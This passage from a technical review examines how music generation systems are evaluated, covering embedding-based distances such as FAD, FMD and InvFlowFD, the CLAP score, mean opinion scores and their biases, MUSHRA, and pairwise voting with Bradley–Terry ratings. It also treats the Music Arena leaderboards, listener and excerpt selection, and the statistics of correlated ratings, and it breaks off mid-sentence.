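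Huang and colleagues mainly compare MAD, which averaged 0.84, with the standard FAD using VGGish, which averaged 0.49. These two metrics differ in both the encoder and the distance formula. FAD with a CLAP encoder also averaged 0.84, and MMD reached 0.92 with the internal activity of Jukebox, an older music generator, so the encoder seems to matter at least as much as the formula. All of these figures are somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues used results from these same tests to choose the best layer of each network and the best way of combining its windows. They then checked MAD against the listeners' choices in MusicPrefs.

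### Why wrong notes go unnoticed

FAD with VGGish had a correlation of −0.69 on the musicality series. In about 85% of the pairs, the collection with more wrong notes got the better score.

VGGish was trained to label sounds, which doesn't require distinguishing a C on the piano from a C sharp. MERT was trained to fill in hidden stretches of music, and MusicGen to predict what comes next. Keeping track of which notes fit helps with both tasks. With MERT or MusicGen as the encoder, FAD's correlation on the same series was 0.78.

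A better distance cannot recover what the encoder has discarded. Jeong shows that if an alteration never moves any clip's embedding by more than η, the smallest mean squared distance needed to move one collection's embeddings onto the other's is at most η². FAD can't exceed that value, however terrible the alteration sounds.

But VGGish embeddings do contain some information about pitch. When Huang and colleagues used the undamaged synthesised music as the reference set instead of FMA-Pop, FAD ranked the damage almost perfectly with every encoder, so the wrong notes must have changed the embeddings. With FMA-Pop as the reference, the much larger difference between synthesised MIDI and real pop recordings presumably hid that change.

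That could even reverse the ranking. Suppose the pop songs lie at 10 on some scale, the clean synthesised music at 0 and the damaged version at 1. The damage reduces the squared distance from the pop songs from 100 to 81, even though it increases the squared distance from the clean version from 0 to 1. Developers evaluating new music have no undamaged version to measure from, so the closest substitute is a reference set that closely matches the intended style and sound.

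### The Fréchet Music Distance

*Frechet Music Distance* (Retkowski, Stępniak and Modrzejewski, 2024) adapts FAD to symbolic music by applying the same formula to embeddings from CLaMP and CLaMP 2, encoders trained to match symbolic music with text descriptions. *BEAT* (2026) used the resulting distance (FMD) to compare its continuations with human ones.

The tests on MAESTRO, a collection of 1,276 virtuoso piano performances, show both what FMD responds to and how much the sample size matters:

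| Compared with all of MAESTRO | FMD |
|---|---|
| 1,000 of its own pieces, at random | 0.28 |
| 500 of its own pieces | 1.62 |
| 100 of its own pieces | 11.14 |
| All pieces, 1% of notes altered in pitch | 0.07 |
| All pieces, 10% of notes altered | 4.86 |
| All pieces, 50% of notes altered | 82.52 |
| MidiCaps, a large mixed MIDI collection | 378.28 |

The pitch changes were random, with a standard deviation of five semitones, and changing one note in ten this way would make a piano performance sound dreadful. Yet 100 unaltered performances score worse than the whole collection with one note in ten changed. Researchers who evaluate only 100 generated pieces could easily mistake the effect of sample size for bad music.

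Similar random changes to the notes' velocity gave an FMD of about zero. The metric is therefore no use for evaluating the loudness of a performance, at least with CLaMP 2.

FMD responds to some broader musical properties. FolkRNN, an older generator of folk tunes, generated tunes only in C major, although its training tunes covered four modes. Compared with all the training tunes, its FMD was 105, against 18 for a small GPT-2 model that used every mode. Compared with only the C major tunes, FolkRNN's score improved to 83 and GPT-2's worsened to 33. Both changes were in the expected direction, but FolkRNN's score was still higher, so its tunes differed from the originals in more than their mode.

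### A distance without a reference set

InvFlowFD, which Ziv and colleagues published in August 2026, replaces the reference set with a trained music generator. The generator, JASCO, uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network computes a direction at each step from noise towards compressed music. InvFlowFD runs this process backwards. A program compresses each clip and takes 100 steps from music towards noise:

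z ← z − 0.01 × M(z, t)

Here z is the compressed clip, M is the direction from the network, and t runs from 1 down to nearly 0. If the clip resembles the music that JASCO learned from, the result should look like the noise JASCO starts from, whose values are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is the Fréchet distance from that noise, with μ and Σ computed over all the moments of all the clips:

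InvFlowFD = ‖μ‖² + tr(I + Σ − 2Σ^½)

where I is the identity matrix. The Gaussian shape is less of an assumption here than in FAD, since the target distribution really is Gaussian.

The score measures how close generated music is to the music JASCO was trained on, about 20,000 hours of it. Ziv and colleagues describe the method as free of any reference set, but the training data serves as one, so developers use the set JASCO's makers chose instead of choosing their own. That set is largely instrumental, so good singing might well score badly.

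In the test with pasted fragments, InvFlowFD's correlation with listeners' judgments was 0.73, better than FAD's with either reference set. It did about as well as FAD for white noise and missing high frequencies, and slightly worse for missing low frequencies. Eight people made the 400 comparisons behind these figures. InvFlowFD also handled subtle damage poorly, rating music cut off above 10 kHz as better than music cut off above 12 kHz. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't solve FAD's sample-size problem.

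### The CLAP score

None of these distances depends on the prompt, so a system that ignored every prompt but produced a good mixture of human-sounding music would do well on all of them. Evaluators therefore usually also report a CLAP score, which uses the CLAP encoder differently from FAD.

CLAP consists of two networks, one for audio and one for text, whose embeddings have the same length. In training, it receives many recordings with their descriptions, and learns to place each recording close to its own description and far from the others. The CLAP score is the cosine of the angle between the embedding a of a clip and the embedding t of its prompt, averaged over all clips:

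CLAP score = (a · t)/(‖a‖ ‖t‖)

The cosine similarity between a clip's embedding and its prompt's embedding is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a clip at (0.8, 0.6) and a prompt at (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The score needs no reference set, and it applies to single clips as well as whole systems.

CLAP measures prompt adherence because it was trained only to match descriptions to recordings. A clumsy slow piano piece and a beautiful one both fit "slow piano" better than "heavy metal", so the network can place them at nearly the same point. In the damage tests, CLAP was also the weakest of the six encoders overall when Huang and colleagues combined it with MAUVE and recall, averaging 0.51 on musicality.

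Quality can still affect the score a little, because music captions include descriptions such as "low quality recording", and a prompt that asks for a clean studio sound makes fidelity part of adherence. A generator could also raise its score by producing the most stereotypical example of what the prompt names, since a piece that combines styles in an unusual way may lie further from any short description.

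## Listening tests: questions, scales and comparisons

Researchers who want to claim that their system is better usually still ask people, because a distance between embeddings cannot show whether anyone enjoys the music. The scores depend a great deal on how they ask and on what else the listener hears in the same session.

### What researchers ask

Besides an overall rating or preference, researchers can ask listeners about separate qualities, or whether a person or a machine made the music. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), which trained a text-to-music system on several automatic rewards at once, had annotators compare two instrumental clips after showing them the text prompt. Annotators gave an overall preference, then separate preferences for audio quality, text relevance and musicality. The audio quality question asked which clip sounded more professional and free of artefacts. The musicality question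 asked which was more aesthetically pleasing, interesting and creative, which is hard to answer for a listener who finds one clip prettier and the other more inventive.

*When Good Harmony Is Not Enough* (2026) separated judgement from taste more carefully. Participants heard three harmonisations of each of six excerpts and answered questions on five-point scales. One question was "How well do the accompanying chords fit the melody?" In another, they rated how well the number of chord changes matched their preference, having stated beforehand whether they liked calm harmony, frequent changes or neither in particular. Someone who disliked busy harmony could therefore still say that the busy chords fitted. But the first question on the questionnaire combined two qualities in one rating, how "natural and pleasant" the music sounded, although music from a drum machine, for example, can easily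 be pleasant without being natural.

Most papers do not let readers check such details. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics*, Silveira, Morais and colleagues (2026) examined 150 music generation papers published from 2020 to 2025 at ISMIR, the main conference on music information retrieval. Only five had working links to the original questionnaire, though some of the 150 may not have included a listening test. Most papers did not give the exact questions either. One, for example, named creativity, naturalness and musicality as its measures, so the researchers used a language model to turn these into full questions, such as "rate the generation quality in terms of creativity".

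This process, with manual checks, produced 284 questions. Silveira and colleagues computed a text embedding for each one, removed those that were nearly redundant, and sorted the remaining 57 into groups by similarity. They found six groups, which a professor of music then named:

| Dimension | Subject of the most representative question |
|---|---|
| Rhythm | Whether the drummer keeps a steady tempo |
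| Melody | Overall quality of the melody |
| Audio | Audio quality |
| Composition | Whether the listener likes the composition |
| Structure | Long-term structure |
| Lyrics | Whether the lyrics give a similar impression to the input text |

There is no separate dimension for harmony, because the procedure either removed questions about it as redundant or put them in broader groups such as melody and composition. Prompt adherence has no separate dimension either, although the lyrics question comes close.

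Silveira and colleagues hope these dimensions will lead to a common questionnaire. However, they derived the dimensions from the wording of the questions, not from listeners' answers. Listeners who like a melody might nearly always praise the rhythm too, in which case two of the dimensions would measure much the same thing. They might also judge harmony quite differently from melody, even though the questions are worded similarly. Silveira and colleagues cite evidence that similarity of wording predicts which answers correlate, but they leave testing the dimensions with listeners to future work.

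### Mean opinion scores

In a mean opinion score (MOS) test, participants hear one clip at a time and grade it, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Researchers average the grades over listeners to score a clip, and over clips to score a system. To add another system, researchers only need to collect grades for its clips. The score also indicates a level of quality, so an average of 1.8 means that listeners found the music poor, even if every other system scored lower.

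Averaging the grades hides disagreement between listeners. A clip that everyone grades 3 gets the same score as one that half the listeners grade 1 and the other half grade 5. Averaging also treats the step from "bad" to "poor" as equal to the step from "good" to "excellent", which may not match how listeners use the scale.

People also use the scale differently. In *TuneJury*, which introduced an automatic judge of music, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the way people use rating scales varies from person to person and session to session, and that the problem is especially bad for music because taste matters so much. Suppose a strict listener would give clips A and B grades of 2 and 3, and a generous one would give them 4 and 5. Both think B is one point better. But if the strict listener hears only B and the generous one hears only A, A scores higher, 4 to 3.

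### The same system, a different score

Even a consistent listener grades a clip partly by comparison with the others in the test. People tend to use the whole scale regardless of how good or bad the clips are, a tendency psychologists call range-equalising bias.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this bias directly. They started from an existing test in which listeners had graded 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesisers but some human recordings. They then ran four new tests with the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 of these, with the original audio but new listeners.

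| Systems in the new test | Largest drop in MOS | Correlation with the old scores, top 11 only |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 0.42 |

In the original test, no listener gave a clip from the top 11 systems a grade of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and the lowest-ranked system lost 1.28 points although its audio had not changed. The bias was partial, because high grades were still more common than low ones. The top systems' scores barely changed, and the largest rise in any of the tests was 0.15 points.

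A narrow test separates similar systems better. Among the 55 pairs formed by the top 11 systems, the original test found statistically significant differences in only two, while the test with just those 11 found them in 25. The number of ratings per system rose only from 304 to 384, which explains little of the change. The statistical correction for multiple comparisons may explain some, since it is stricter when there are more pairs. The low correlation of 0.42 is less alarming because the original test could barely rank the top 11.

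Researchers who compare their system with the latest rivals unintentionally narrow the range of quality in the test. The speech synthesiser Tacotron 2 had a MOS of 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that these tests also differed in their listeners, sentences and training data, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the narrower range. But a new system that scored 3.8 in the 2022 study would look worse than Tacotron 2 if its score were compared with the one from 2018, even though it might be far better.

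These experiments used speech, and results for music could differ somewhat. But music researchers use the same scale and compare their systems with ever better rivals, so they should expect the same problem. MOS values of 4.1 in one paper and 3.7 in another do not show which system is better. Only scores from the same test are comparable, and even then a half-point gap may reflect a small difference in quality if all the systems were good.

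### Tests that need an original

Audio engineers have long used formats that give listeners a fixed point of comparison. In MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"), the listener can play an original recording and switch freely between several processed versions of it, grading each from 0 to 100 on a scale labelled from "bad" to "excellent". One of the versions, the hidden reference, is an unmarked copy of the original. Another, the anchor, is deliberately poor, typically the original without any sound above 3.5 kHz.

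The hidden reference exposes careless listeners, because anyone paying attention should give it close to 100. The standard recommends excluding people who grade it below 90 on more than 15% of the items. The anchor is meant to set the lower part of the scale. In *ODAQ* (2024), an open dataset of MUSHRA ratings from two laboratories, most average scores above 95 were for the hidden reference. The lowest average was 10.6 rather than 0, since people tend to avoid the ends of the scale.

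Anchors do not stop the other clips from influencing scores. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier study that kept the anchors constant and varied the proportion of good and bad versions around them, and the scores still changed.

ITU-R BS.1116, a standard from the International Telecommunication Union, is for testing faults so slight that many people would miss them. A trained listener hears the known original and two other clips, one processed and one a hidden copy of the original. The listener grades both clips from 1 (very annoying impairment) to 5 (imperceptible impairment). The result is the processed clip's grade minus the hidden original's. For example, grades of 4.3 and 5.0 give −0.7. A listener who can't hear the fault will confuse the two clips about half the time, so the differences will average close to zero.

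Both formats work well for testing a music generator's encoder and decoder. Researchers can compress a human recording with the encoder, restore it with the decoder and ask listeners to compare the result with the original. For music generated from a prompt, which has no original, Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend preference tests instead.

Making the reference a human recording that fits the same prompt would not solve the problem, even if listeners graded quality rather than similarity to it. The human recording may not be the best clip, and the rule for excluding careless listeners would also exclude people who honestly preferred a generated one.

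### Choosing between two clips

Pairwise comparison doesn't require an original or a shared scale. The strict listener and the generous listener in the earlier example would both choose B over A, whatever grades they would give. Kim and colleagues prefer pairwise comparison for this reason, and cite evidence that its measurements vary less than direct ratings.

Choosing between two clips gives less information than grading them. It doesn't show whether the winner was any good, or how large the difference was, because a win rate mostly measures how consistently listeners notice and care about a difference. If two clips differ only by a faint hiss in one, every listener might choose the clean one, giving a 100% win rate for a trivial improvement. Comparing every pair of systems also becomes a lot of work as systems are added, since 5 systems form 10 pairs and 20 form 190.

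Researchers also have to decide what to do when a listener has no preference. For example, 100 listeners might compare systems A and B, with 45 choosing A, 15 choosing B and 40 calling it a tie.

| Treatment of ties | Win rate of A |
|---|---|
| Count only outright wins | 45% |
| Count each tie as half a win for both | 65% |
| Discard ties | 75% |

Without a tie button, the 40 undecided listeners would have to pick one. If they guessed evenly, A would again get about 65%, with some extra random noise. If a paper reports a win rate without explaining how it counted ties, the lead could be anywhere from modest to large.

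Discarding disputed pairs has a similar effect. *MR-FlowDPO* used agreement among five annotators to filter out ambiguous pairs before calculating its win rates. If, for example, the winning system leads 30 to 10 on the clear pairs and the other 60 pairs are evenly split, filtering raises its win rate from 60% to 75%, but the higher figure describes only the pairs on which people agreed. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) instead had three professional raters judge every pair and counted all their votes.

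### From wins to strengths

A table of win rates for every pair of systems is hard to read, and many pairs may have few votes or none. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses the votes to estimate a single strength score for each system.

It is easiest to derive using odds, the number of times one system wins for each time it loses. The model rests on one assumption, that odds multiply along a chain:

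odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

Pick any system R as a fixed point, and define the strength π of system i as its odds against R. Going from i to j by way of R then gives

odds(i over j) = odds(i over R) × odds(R over j) = π_i/π_j

A probability equals odds/(1 + odds), so

P(i beats j) = π_i/(π_i + π_j)

Many papers use the logarithm of the strength, s = ln π, which turns the formula into

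P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

Suppose A beats B 70 times in 100, and B beats C 60 times in 100. The odds are 70/30 = 2.33 and 60/40 = 1.5, and their product is 3.5. A should therefore beat C with probability 3.5/4.5, or about 78%, even though no listener has compared the two. If C's strength is set to 1, B's is 1.5 and A's is 3.5.

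Real votes rarely fit the model exactly. If listeners then compare A with C and A wins only 65 times in 100, no set of strengths can match all three results. Researchers usually choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable (maximum likelihood). Here the best fit gives A a 65% chance of winning against B and 70% against C, and B a 55% chance against C. With 100 votes per pair, a mismatch this large could still be due to chance.

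Leaderboards often put the scores on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, A would be 218 points above C, and B would be 70 points above C.

### When one ranking does not fit

The chain assumption fails if people want different things. For example, a third of listeners might rank the systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, so A beats B 67% of the time. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A 67% of the time.

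Each listener in this example is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. Fitted to votes on all three pairs, the Bradley–Terry model gives the systems equal strengths and predicts 50% for every comparison. Fitted to votes on only the first two pairs, it predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

Systems can also have different specialities, so overall win rates depend on the mix of prompts. If A beats B on 80% of pop prompts and 30% of classical ones, its overall win rate is 55% when the prompts are evenly divided and 75% when nine in ten are pop. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* therefore also fits the model separately for each genre. This helps with specialities, but listeners' tastes can still differ within a genre, and each genre's ranking is based on fewer votes.

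### Music Arena

Kim, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Music Arena*, introduced a public website that collects pairwise votes continuously, following the example of Chatbot Arena for language models. Instead of paying participants, it lets them use music generators for free. Each vote, which the site calls a battle, works like this:

1. A visitor types a prompt. A language model rejects prompts that refer to copyrighted music or ask for offensive content, and works out whether the visitor wants vocals or a particular length.
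2. The site picks two suitable systems at random. It waits for both to finish and delivers the tracks together, so that a faster system gains no advantage.
3. The visitor can play the tracks in any order, without seeing their names or lengths. The voting buttons unlock after four seconds of each.
4. The visitor chooses A, B, "tie" or "both are bad".
5. The site reveals the systems' names and invites written comments. Visitors who chose a winner can download it.

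In pairwise comparison, the "both are bad" option separates two poor tracks from two excellent ones, which would otherwise both count as ties. Researchers who reuse the data mostly discard these votes. *APEX* (2026), a study of popularity prediction, took four months of data and dropped ties, "both bad" votes and battles with missing audio, leaving 1,259 battles among eight systems. For TuneJury, Kim and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each system but also removed "both bad" votes. If such votes are mostly for difficult prompts, a ranking without them describes only the prompts that at least one system handled acceptably.

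The site also logs when each track plays and pauses, although it can't detect jumps within a track. The paper includes the full record of one battle, for a Celtic punk song about Music Arena. One system made a 192-second track and the other a 30-second one. The visitor played the long one for about 49 seconds in total and the short one to the end, then voted for the long one. The visitor commented that its sound was much better, though "the style wasn't quite what I asked for". The visitor also described the losing track as shorter, so listeners can still notice a track's length when they play it to the end, even if the site hides it.

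*Music Arena*, a conference presentation by Chiang, Saito and colleagues (2025), reported that when visitors to the site compare two tracks, the median listening time for the first is three times that for the second. Perhaps people need less time once they have something to compare with, or perhaps they lose patience. If the site assigns systems to positions at random, this difference adds noise without favouring any system. But a vote after a few seconds can hardly reflect whether a three-minute song is coherent.

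When Music Arena opened, it had too few votes for a leaderboard. Kim and colleagues planned one that would also show each system's speed and what is known about its training data. Music Arena releases its votes monthly. For TuneJury, Kim and colleagues used 2,039 battles from July 2025 to January 2026, including ties. They later added 799 decisive battles from February and March 2026 and 397 from April. These are modest numbers for comparing more than a dozen systems.

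*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) used the votes to study what visitors care about. An automatic judge scored each track for musicality and prompt adherence, and a regression tested which score better explained the votes. Musicality explained them far better, which fits the example of the visitor who forgave the wrong style. But both scores were predictions, so if the judge measured adherence less accurately than musicality, adherence would seem less important than it is.

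A single vote also doesn't reliably predict what another listener would choose. Two of TuneJury's authors judged 30 of the battles themselves and matched the recorded votes about as often as their program, which matched 72% of the votes on the larger set. Thirty battles is a small sample, but if the figure is roughly right, another listener would disagree with more than a quarter of the votes.

The votes come from people who visit a research website and try AI music with their own prompts. Kim and colleagues expected most users to be Americans and AI enthusiasts, and acknowledge that their users do not represent the world's population. The prompts are more realistic than those a researcher would make up, because visitors ask for music they want to hear or at least test, but they may not resemble what a film composer or someone looking for background music would request.

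### A second arena with the same name

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs its own Music Arena, separate from the academic one of the same name. According to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the public can vote, but only votes from its vetted evaluators count towards the ratings. Evaluators must hear at least ten seconds of each track, and most tracks last about three minutes. The company fits a Bradley–Terry model and rescales the strengths to resemble Elo ratings.

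The leaderboard for songs with vocals, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, covers 13 models with more than 3,000 votes each. The last column of this selection assumes the usual chess scale:

| Model | Possible ranks | Rating | 95% interval | Expected wins against the last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1–2 | 1144 | 1126–1162 | 74% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1–2 | 1132 | 1114–1150 | 72% |
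| Mureka V9.5 | 3 | 1102 | 1084–1120 | 69% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 4–6 | 1051 | 1033–1069 | 62% |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 7–9 | 1016 | 998–1034 | 57% |
| Melodia v3 | 13 | 964 | 946–982 | – |

The differences between the models are smaller than their ranks make them look. Suno's flagship would beat its faster model only about 52% of the time, and it isn't clear from the votes which of the two is better. The last-placed model would still win about one in four comparisons against the first.

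Artificial Analysis does not disclose how many evaluators it has or how it selects them. The thousands of votes could come from a small group of people with similar tastes, and readers could not tell this from the narrow intervals.

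## Listening tests: excerpts, listeners and statistical analysis

A listening test with any rating format can mislead if the clips are hand-picked or the listeners are unsuited to the question, and neither problem will show up in a confidence interval.

### Choosing the excerpts

A listening test covers only a few of the clips a system can generate. If researchers pick those clips by ear, the ratings partly measure how well they picked. Suppose the quality of a system's clips varies with a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. The best of ten clips is then, on average, 0.77 points above the system's own average. Researchers who compare their system's best clip out of ten with their rivals' first attempts could therefore make an equally good system look clearly better. Picking is reasonable if it matches how people use the system, since many musicians generate several versions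 and keep one. In that case, researchers need to pick clips the same way for every system.

Automatic filters also affect what a listening test measures. In the early 2020s, researchers compared four symbolic systems that imitated Classical string quartets, and used a program to discard excerpts that copied too much of the training data. It removed 44% of the excerpts from MusicVAE, a neural network, and 56% of those from Music Transformer. The ratings therefore describe these systems combined with a plagiarism filter, which most users wouldn't have.

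The choice of prompts also matters. *TASTE* (2026), which introduced a system that writes piano music from descriptions, drew 24 prompts using a fixed random seed, with quotas for five emotions, and used each system's first output. This leaves little room for favouritism. But it drew only from prompts for which every system had produced at least ten seconds of audio, so a system that often stopped early would not have received lower ratings for it.

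Listeners in that test heard only the first 30 seconds of each piece, which is too little to judge its long-range structure, but longer excerpts soon tire people. In *Etude* (2025), which evaluated piano covers of songs, each listener heard the original and seven piano versions of each of four songs. At 60 seconds per clip, that takes 32 minutes. Complete three-minute songs would take over an hour and a half.

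Clips need to be matched in loudness because listeners easily mistake a slightly louder clip for a better one. *TASTE* scaled all clips to the same peak, which matches loudness only roughly. Suppose one clip plays steadily at half the maximum amplitude, while another plays at a quarter of it except for a single crash at the maximum. Scaling by peak doubles the amplitude of the first clip and leaves the second unchanged, so for nearly the whole excerpt the first has four times the amplitude of the second, a difference of 12 decibels. Matching the average loudness avoids this problem.

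### Giving symbolic music a sound

*Between the AI and Me* (2024), a study of progressive metal, points out that people who perform and mix a symbolic system's output add something of their own. Most researchers use a synthesiser instead, often with a soundfont, which is a set of recorded notes for each instrument.

A poor piano sound probably lowers ratings of the composition, but the evidence for this is indirect. *Computoser* (2014) describes a composing program that used a free set of sounds. In a survey of 44 people, 41% gave "artificial sound" as a main reason for disliking its pieces. Listeners also notice differences between synthesisers. In *Text-to-Speech Synthesis Techniques for MIDI-to-Audio Synthesis* (2021), 224 people rated the sound of the piano, rather than the music, in clips from 20 sources. They preferred Pianoteq, which calculates the sound from a physical model of a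 piano, to every other synthesis method, and rated it at least as highly as real recordings.

Automatic scores for a piece's content can also depend on how it sounds. *SMART* (2025) played the same ten pieces with five soundfonts and scored them with Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics. The average score for content enjoyment ranged from 5.35 to 6.60 out of 10, while the score for production quality ranged only from 7.32 to 7.88. Changing only the soundfont thus affected the content score more than the production score. People might react differently, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing symbolic systems across papers that use different soundfonts.

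Within one test, researchers can play everything through the same synthesiser. *Etude* transcribed the human pianist's recording to MIDI and synthesised the result, so that the sound of a real piano would not give the human version an advantage. However, any transcription errors then count against the pianist.

The same arrangement can suit one system better than another. In *Harmonization and Evaluation; Tweaking the Parameters on Human Listeners* (2022), 61 people judged melodies generated by two algorithms and played either by a solo piano or by a small group with added harmony. The fuller arrangement affected the two algorithms' melodies differently and made the listeners' preferences clearer, although the same algorithm remained the favourite. The study used only eight melodies, so another set might have given a different result.

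In *Effects of Added Vocals and Human Production to AI-composed Music*, Dallas and Morreale made versions of four software-composed songs with human or automatic production, and with or without a human singer. Forty listeners, who did not know that software was involved, rated the human productions no higher than the automatic ones. Adding vocals lowered enjoyment from 4.26 to 3.09 on a seven-point scale. Over a third of the comments criticised the lyrics, which were also computer-generated, so the words may have done more harm than the singing. The researchers also had to record the human versions at home because of the pandemic, and better production might have made a difference.

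### Choosing the listeners

Crowd workers are quick to recruit, but some answer without listening. If 60% of attentive listeners prefer system A and 30% of the workers vote at random, A's expected share of the votes falls to 57%. Detecting that preference takes about twice as many votes as detecting a 60% preference.

Researchers can catch careless listeners by asking them to pick a particular answer, playing the same clip twice, or checking how long they took. In the string-quartet comparison, the researchers dropped the ratings of nine of the 50 participants, who had finished too quickly to have heard all their excerpts. Carelessness may also be a sign that the test is too long. *Harmonization and Evaluation* attributes many of its failed attention checks to fatigue, even though the number of melodies was kept small. Researchers should set the rules for exclusion before they see the results,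 so that they can't choose the rule that suits their system.

Attentive listeners may still lack the knowledge to answer the question. Lerch and colleagues note that recognising the norms of a style usually takes some expertise, so a lay listener may not know what distinguishes a Bach chorale from other classical music. The string-quartet comparison used listeners with a median of 13 years' musical training, partly because music students learn to judge the notes separately from the expressiveness of the performance. Such expertise is scarce, however, and according to *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025), all 13,740 ratings in the MusicEval collection came from two conservatory teachers and 12 advanced students.

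Trained listeners may also be stricter. Among the 22 listeners in *TASTE*, the Spearman correlation between musical training and average rating was −0.48, though with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.75. Listeners with more and less training agreed on which two sources were best and matched music to its description equally well. Training made no detectable difference to the ratings in the string-quartet comparison, which had few novices, or in the study by Dallas and Morreale. If training mostly lowers a listener's scores for all systems by a similar amount, it matters little for ranking systems within one test, but it is another reason not to compare mean opinion scores from different tests.

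### Folk tunes and expert players

Bob Sturm, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, runs a contest in which players of traditional music judge generated tunes. Sturm (2023), in *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2022*, describes a round in which five systems imitated the 350 Irish reels in a collection from 1907. A reel is a fast dance tune, usually in parts of eight bars. The round had four steps:

1. For each system, the team submitted 1,000 tunes and chose one for judging. The organisers added nine at random, which made 50 tunes in all.
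2. Four expert players, working alone, rejected any tune that was plagiarised, lacked the rhythm of a reel, or used an uncharacteristic mode (roughly, the wrong scale).
3. They scored the remaining tunes from 1 to 5 for structure and for melody. The questions for structure included whether one could dance a reel to the tune.
4. They met to discuss their favourites and award prizes.

The panel rejected two tunes as copies of existing reels, "The Dairy Maid" and "Green Garters". Two judges thought the first part of a third tune was mostly "The Abbey" reel, but another argued that many traditional tunes resemble each other and that rejecting this one would be harsh. Listeners who did not know the repertoire would probably have missed all three resemblances.

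The judges applied different standards to rhythm and mode. Judge C rejected eight tunes for rhythm and one for mode, and judge D rejected eight for rhythm and nine for mode. Judges A and B were more lenient, and the discussion revealed that they had overlooked small faults that a player would correct. Judge B recalled that the winning jig in the 2020 contest had contained one "truly awful" note, which the panel had changed.

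These differences in strictness would matter more with fewer judges per tune. *MusicAI Challenge 2020*, the call for the first contest, describes a plan for only two judges per tune, drawn from a panel of four. A system would be at a disadvantage if the two stricter judges rated its tunes more often than the two more lenient judges did.

Even the winning tune did not get every judge's vote at first. Judge B had left it out but said that the choice might have been different "in a different mood on a different day". One of the two tunes that shared second prize was judge B's favourite of all 50, but judge C refused to vote for it. Judge D had written that its melody went nowhere, then voted for it after hearing judge B's case. The discussion brought out reasons that a score can't convey, but because of it the final votes, unlike the scores from the third step, were not four independent opinions.

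The other second-place tune nearly missed that rank because its piano rendering mishandled the pickup (the short lead-in before the first full bar). Judge D marked the tune as undanceable but, after hearing it without the pickup, wanted to put it near the top.

*The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2021* used five professional musicians to judge slängpolskor, a kind of Swedish dance tune. The judges spent 23 hours on the 50 tunes before the discussion began, so few developers could use such a panel often. The contest also provides a rare comparison of random and hand-picked output. Sturm (2022) reported in *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2021 Stages 2 & 3 results* that six of the winning team's nine random tunes were among the judges' favourites, while the tune the team had chosen itself received only an honourable mention. The team's own choice did no better than random selection, but this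 was only one team.

### Ratings that are not independent

Most formulas for confidence intervals assume that every rating is independent. Ratings by one person are not, because a strict listener is strict every time. If n ratings have a variance of s², each listener gives m of them, and two ratings by the same listener have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average = (s²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

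With ten ratings per listener and a correlation of 0.2, the factor in brackets is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. A hundred ratings from ten people therefore give about as much information as 36 ratings from 36 different people, and a confidence interval calculated as if the hundred ratings were independent is too narrow by a factor of 1.7 (the square root of 2.8).

Extra ratings from the same people soon add very little precision. In MusicEval, 14 experts rated about 980 clips each, giving 13,740 ratings. At the same correlation between one listener's ratings, these would estimate the overall average no more precisely than one rating each from about 70 people.

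The problem is smaller when researchers compare systems and every listener rates all of them, because a strict listener lowers every system's score equally. For *SAGE-Music* (2025), six amateur musicians rated ten models' continuations of 40 openings, 400 in all. Each opening went to one musician, who rated all ten continuations, so differences in strictness cancel out. The musicians' tastes can still bias the comparison. If two of the six love busy drum parts, a model that writes them gains an advantage that rating more openings would not remove.

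A mixed-effects model handles these influences together:

rating = system + listener + clip + remaining error

A mixed-effects model estimates a separate value for each system but treats the listeners and clips as random samples from larger populations. The intervals around the system estimates widen when listeners or clips vary a lot. Researchers can add a term for each listener's preference for each system. A similar model works for pairwise votes.

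### More clips or more listeners

Clips need their own term in the statistical model because they are a sample too. Suppose again that the quality of one system's clips has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that individual ratings vary around a clip's true quality with a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, this example ignores differences between listeners.

| Design | Ratings | Standard error of the system's average |
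|---|---|---|
| 100 listeners, the same 5 clips | 500 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 listeners, the same 5 clips | 5,000 | 0.22 |
| 100 listeners, 5 different clips each | 500 | 0.05 |

Recruiting ten times as many listeners hardly helps if everyone hears the same five clips, because the test would then give a very precise estimate of the quality of those clips but little information about the system that generated them.

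Ens and Pasquier (2020), in *Improved Listening Experiment Design for Generative Systems*, made the same argument using real data. They used the variation between listeners and between clips in an earlier listening test to calculate the power of different designs, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference. For the same number of ratings, giving each listener new clips produced on average 2.3 times the power of playing everyone the same ones. The exact figure depends on how much the clips varied in that test, but generating more clips takes almost no effort, so researchers have little reason to reuse a handful.

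### How many votes a comparison needs

Suppose listeners choose between systems A and B, and a share p of all possible votes would go to A. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent votes they need is about

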